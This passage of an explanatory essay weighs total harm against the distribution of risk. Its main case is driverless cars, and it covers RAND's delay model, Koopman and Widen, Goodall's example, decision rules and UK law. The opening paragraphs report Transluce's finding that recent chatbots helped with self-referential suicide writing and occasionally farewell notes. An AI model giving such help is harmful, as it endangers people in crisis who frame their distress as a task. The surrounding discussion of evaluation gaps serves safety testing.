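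Transluce also found that recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. A test of obvious crises would miss this weakness. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models aren't good at detecting distress in requests like these. This puts users who present their situation as a task at risk, and that framing may also make them especially hard to find in real conversations.

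The test can compare types of user, but it has little data on any one type for a particular model. Each model version averaged about four conversations with each simulated user. If none went wrong, the true failure rate for that user could still be as high as 53%. Evaluators could run more simulations for the users who seem worst served, which is much easier than waiting for data from more people in crisis.

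Tests with simulated users can't measure how often the same real person receives harmful replies. A developer could estimate this by counting flagged replies per user over several months and publishing the distribution, including the average for the worst-affected users. The estimate would have to account for false alarms, which accumulate for heavy users. If a detector wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, someone who receives 5,000 harmless replies will have about five flags.

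## Whether a lower total can justify a higher risk for some

When measurements show that a system harms fewer people in total but more people in one group, someone has to decide whether to use it. Most published arguments about this decision concern driverless cars. They are partly hypothetical, because Waymo's latest crash figures show no type of road user at higher risk than with human drivers.

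The argument for deploying such a system has four steps:

1. The system will harm fewer people in total.
2. Delay therefore costs lives.
3. Nobody is entitled to the present distribution of risk.
4. So the system should go into use as soon as it lowers the total.

Koopman and Widen quote a counterexample from Goodall (2021). If driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, they save 900 lives overall, yet Goodall thought they might still be unacceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 20 million people has 2,500 road deaths a year, 2,000 of them car occupants and 500 pedestrians. With driverless cars, 1,000 occupants and 600 pedestrians would die.

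### The cost of waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes the best-known support for the second step, a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American mileage after 40 years. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars then take 30 years to reach 80% of mileage. By 2070 the early launch has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Across the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, although the totals were sometimes similar, according to RAND.

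The difference of 520,000 lives averages 26,000 for each year of delay. But that is the cost of holding back a whole industry for two decades, so it says little about a three-month delay while one company fixes one fault. The model also assumes that the cars improve faster the more they drive. If developers could learn as much from simulators, waiting would cost less. (Kalra's husband was president of the driverless vehicle company Nuro at the time. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.)

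The model counts only total deaths, so it can't show who gains and who loses. Koopman and Widen point out that launching an immature system can also transfer risk between generations, exposing people on the road now to extra risk so that later road users will be safer. In the early-launch scenario, the cars are already safer than human drivers on average, so this objection applies only to groups for whom the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

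### What a positive risk balance requires

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". It added that if the balance is clearly positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road, and introducing them may even be a moral duty.

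This is probably the most authoritative statement of the case for deployment, but it isn't a full endorsement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that the industry usually singles out the positive risk balance. The rule containing that balance also puts the protection of individuals ahead of any utilitarian calculation.

The Commission came closest to Goodall's problem when it considered how to program cars for unavoidable crashes. It thought that software designed to minimize the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who those few will be. That reasoning doesn't cover a pedestrian who never rides in a car, because in Goodall's example the pedestrian's risk rises from the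 first day.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group for the European Commission, sets the condition that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should face more risk of harm than with conventional driving. The condition applies separately to each new model and each software update, so a company can't justify an update that raises one group's risk by pointing to the safety of its whole fleet. Lower emissions or less congestion can't make up for more injuries either. This rule would prohibit the cars in Goodall's example.

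The third step of the argument challenges this rule because the rule takes human driving as the baseline, and that baseline isn't obviously fair. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes that carmakers already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants but endanger people in smaller cars, and that few people think this is wrong. Berkey finds it troubling, especially since the buyers tend to be wealthier. But if the present distribution of risk has no special standing, the one produced by the new software has none either, so the third step removes one objection to deployment without providing a reason for it.

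### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine that road deaths fall by half, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also imagine that pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a driverless car rolled through a stop sign.

The school bus case concerns how risk is distributed. School bus crashes now kill only about four American children a year, so halving the roughly 40,000 road deaths in this way would multiply children's risk of dying in one several thousand times. The stop sign case is different because pedestrians are much safer than before and nobody else has to face a higher risk. The objection is that each death results from an obvious violation that the manufacturer could have prevented.

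In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman adds a case in which affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022. If that number tripled and nobody else died on the roads, total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600.

All these cases are extreme, as Koopman and Widen admit about their own. They are good evidence that something besides the total matters, but they don't help much in deciding whether a lower total justifies a 5% rise in one group's risk.

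Much of the argument is also a prediction that the public won't accept such outcomes, which doesn't show that they are wrong. Koopman and Widen cite research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. A regulator who waited for that would give up most of the benefit. But public reaction also affects total harm. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, and thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

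Koopman and Widen use the term *risk subsidy* for cases where other safety equipment masks the harm from an automated feature. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over a given distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when a person drives and 90 when the computer does. The manufacturer can truthfully claim 10% fewer crashes than average, even though switching the computer on raises the crash rate by 12.5%. Comparing the same cars under manual and computer control would reveal the increase.

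Their real-world example of risk subsidy is mistaken, however. They cite Goodall's study of Tesla's Autopilot as showing an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than off. But the 11% is Goodall's correction for drivers' ages, which applies whether Autopilot is on or off.

### Who the losers are

The moral case against shifting risk onto some people may depend on whether we can identify them in advance, whether they gain anything from the system, and whether they were already worse off.

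In Goodall's example, it is possible that nobody loses. If all 20 million people ride and walk equally often, each person's yearly risk of death on the road falls from 125 to 80 per million. The extra danger on foot is then the price of a larger gain in the car. But suppose 4 million people never ride in cars, and they suffer 40% of the pedestrian deaths:

| Deaths per million people per year | Human driving | Driverless cars |
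|---|---|---|
| 16 million who ride and walk | 144 | 85 |
| 4 million who never ride | 50 | 60 |

The people who never ride are now identifiable, and they gain nothing to offset the extra risk.

If the only aim is to minimize total harm, these considerations matter only where they affect the total. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen discusses an amended version of this aim, in which many small losses can't outweigh a grave one. Under this version, a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars should choose the rock slide. But the amendment doesn't help the pedestrians here, since people die under either option.

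On another view, a given reduction in risk counts for more if it goes to people who are worse off. The result depends on how we define "worse off". If it means being at the highest risk, this view would favour the driverless cars, because the people who never ride are the safer group in both columns. Measuring risk per hour on the road, as Bonnefon and colleagues suggest, could reverse this, and so could defining "worse off" by income. Berkey expects early driverless cars to go mainly to wealthier people. If these cars put their own occupants first in every conflict, they would shift risk onto people who can't afford them.

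Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, a decision is justified only if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Individual objections are compared with each other, not added up. Someone who never rides can object to an extra risk of 10 in a million per year, but a rider can object to keeping human drivers, which would mean an extra risk of 59 in a million per year. Judged by size alone, the rider's objection is stronger, regardless of how many riders there are. Contractualism therefore doesn't automatically favor the people whose risk would rise under the change.

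The strength of an objection also depends on whether the person had a choice. Kauppinen argues that people who knowingly create a risk should bear it before bystanders do. Car users endanger others by travelling in a heavy, fast machine, while people on foot endanger almost no one. So if harm is unavoidable, a driverless car should by default put more of the risk on its user than on an innocent bystander. This assumes the user had a reasonable alternative, which someone who can't walk far may not have.

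The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that when a user's car crashes, the user did nothing different from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove the blame without making it fair to pass the burden to someone who took no part. This seems right to the extent that the user benefits from the trip and the bystander doesn't. Berkey also thinks vehicle occupants may have to bear a larger share of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists.

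### Objections to protecting every group

A rule that no group may be made worse off gives each group a veto. If the only choice were between human drivers and the cars in Goodall's example, a veto by pedestrians would result in 900 more deaths a year. Berkey generally accepts an unequal distribution when it is necessary to reduce total harm, even if some people don't benefit, but pedestrians' special claims might change the conclusion here.

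The rule also depends on how we draw the groups. Almost any change in traffic will kill some people who would otherwise have lived, and critics could define a group around them afterwards, just as they can around a classifier's errors. Even real patterns can be hard to interpret. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin is one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls, so a robotaxi is more likely to get in a fire engine's way there even if it drives no worse. Bonnefon and colleagues avoid most of the problem by naming categories in advance, based on how people travel. With categories this broad, though, the rate for pedestrians could fall while the rate for children on foot rises.

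The *levelling-down objection* is that aiming for equality itself can make people worse off without helping anyone, as happened with the score that added twice the standard deviation to the mean loss. Berkey avoids this objection by giving priority to reducing total harm. A ban on making any group worse off also avoids it, because raising one group's risk doesn't bring another group within its limit.

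### Three decision rules

A regulator can combine the total and the distribution in different ways. Suppose engineers can offer two more versions of the cars in Goodall's example, which drive more slowly near pedestrians but have more collisions with other vehicles:

| Deaths per year | Occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Fast version | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
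| Moderate version | 1,350 | 480 | 1,830 |
| Cautious version | 1,650 | 350 | 2,000 |

If O is the number of occupant deaths and P the number of pedestrian deaths, the rules are:

- Minimize the total, O + P. This selects the fast version.
- Minimize O + P subject to O ≤ 2,000 and P ≤ 500, so that neither group does worse than with human drivers. This selects the moderate version.
- Minimize a weighted sum, O + wP, where w is the weight on a pedestrian's death. This selects the fast version if w is below 2.6 and the cautious version if it is above 2.6.

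The moderate version is never the best choice under a weighted sum, whatever the weight. At w = 2.6 the fast and cautious versions both score 2,560 and the moderate one scores worse, at 2,598. At any other weight, at least one of the other two still beats it. Using a weighted sum can therefore rule out a compromise that using a limit would lead to. A small change in the weight can also have a large effect. Raising w from 2.5 to 2.7 switches the choice between the fast and cautious versions, which adds 650 occupant deaths and prevents 250 pedestrian deaths.

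Koopman rejects weighted sums because they let one group's safety concerns outweigh another's. The alternative is to set a threshold for each concern and require a system to meet every threshold. These concerns include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, and compliance with traffic law.

But limits also trade some lives for others, though less openly. Choosing the moderate version over the fast one saves 120 pedestrians but results in 350 more occupant deaths, or about three for each pedestrian saved. If the fast version were the only alternative to human driving, the same limit would result in ten more occupant deaths for each pedestrian saved. A regulator who uses limits should calculate this ratio and decide whether it is acceptable.

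Limits are also hard to enforce. Even if the true pedestrian risk stayed the same, chance alone could easily move the yearly count from 500 to 460 or 540. The regulator has to decide whether the company must prove that a group is no worse off or critics must prove that it is. For a small group, whichever side has to provide the proof could rarely do so.

Developers also use weighted sums in driving software. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a cost function that covers the average risk to everyone in traffic, the differences between their risks, and rare but severe outcomes. A large enough weight on differences would bring back levelling down. If the function adds two people's risks plus λ times the gap between them, risks of 2 and 6 give a total of 8 + 4λ, while risks of 5 and 6 give 11 + λ. When λ is above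 1, the second pair has the lower total, so the software would choose it even though it is worse for one person and better for nobody.

### Redesign and compensation

Redesign can avoid some of these choices. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that most planning software considers risk only from the car's point of view, or assumes the risk is the same for everyone. A collision that barely shakes a car's passengers could kill a cyclist, so minimizing the car's risk doesn't minimize the cyclist's. The paper proposes software that can switch between the perspectives of different road users. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars could slow down near cyclists and leave them more room, as long as the cars can detect cyclists reliably and total harm to other road users doesn't rise above its present level.

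Redesign takes time, however. Suppose the fast version is ready now and the moderate one will take another year. Waiting would mean 900 more deaths overall that year than launching the fast version, but launching it would mean 100 more pedestrian deaths than with human drivers. Under a strict limit, the company would have to wait. It might avoid the dilemma by starting on motorways, where there are few pedestrians and occupants would still benefit.

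Compensation is another option. Bonnefon and colleagues call for fair payments to crash victims, perhaps through insurance that pays out regardless of fault. Money can't make up for a death, but riders could also pay people who never ride in advance for the added risk. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the 40 extra deaths each year among the 4 million people who never ride amount to $400 million, or $100 per person. Riders could cover that with $25 each, in return for a safety gain worth almost $600 each. The money could instead pay for safer crossings, which would reduce the risk.

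Payment may not answer the objection. Bonnefon and colleagues describe an unfair burden as one that people bear without adequate compensation, but they also hold that nobody's life may be sacrificed for other social goods. Compensation can also create bad incentives. Koopman and Widen mention the argument that injured people in disadvantaged areas are likely to receive less compensation, which would make it cheaper to test immature vehicles there.

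### What the law asks

Courts judge a driver's conduct in the particular case, whatever the driver's past record. Koopman and Widen want the law to treat computer drivers the same way. Under their *reasonable human driver* standard, a court would ask after each crash whether an attentive, unimpaired person would have avoided or reduced the harm. If so, the manufacturer would be liable, no matter how good the fleet's safety record was.

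The standard deals well with the stop sign case. It also protects some groups indirectly, because a car fails the standard whenever it hits a child whom an attentive driver would have seen. But it doesn't ensure that the benefits are shared fairly. Software would meet the standard if it was far better than any human at protecting a car's occupants but only as good as a reasonable driver at protecting pedestrians.

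American vehicle regulation also focuses on specific behaviour. NHTSA acts against defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen report that it hasn't historically considered a vehicle's net effect on safety. This approach suits faults like the one that led to Waymo's school bus recall, but it can miss a general decline in safety. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become more dangerous, yet there might be no defect that would justify a recall. Some limit on total harm is therefore still necessary.

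Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two approaches. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the principles must serve two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

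The fast version would meet the second aim, with 900 fewer deaths. It could meet the first only if a vehicle has to be as safe as a careful driver overall, rather than for each kind of road user. It would fail the stricter test because it kills more pedestrians than average drivers do, and careful drivers presumably kill fewer than average drivers do.

Neither aim mentions particular groups. But according to the British transport safety body PACTS (2024), the government promised in its notes on the bill to include a principle on equality and fairness, so that automated vehicles would not make vulnerable road users worse off. In June 2026, the government opened a consultation on a draft of the principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The effect of a fairness principle would depend on who counts as vulnerable, and on whether regulators treat it as a firm limit or weigh it against other considerations.
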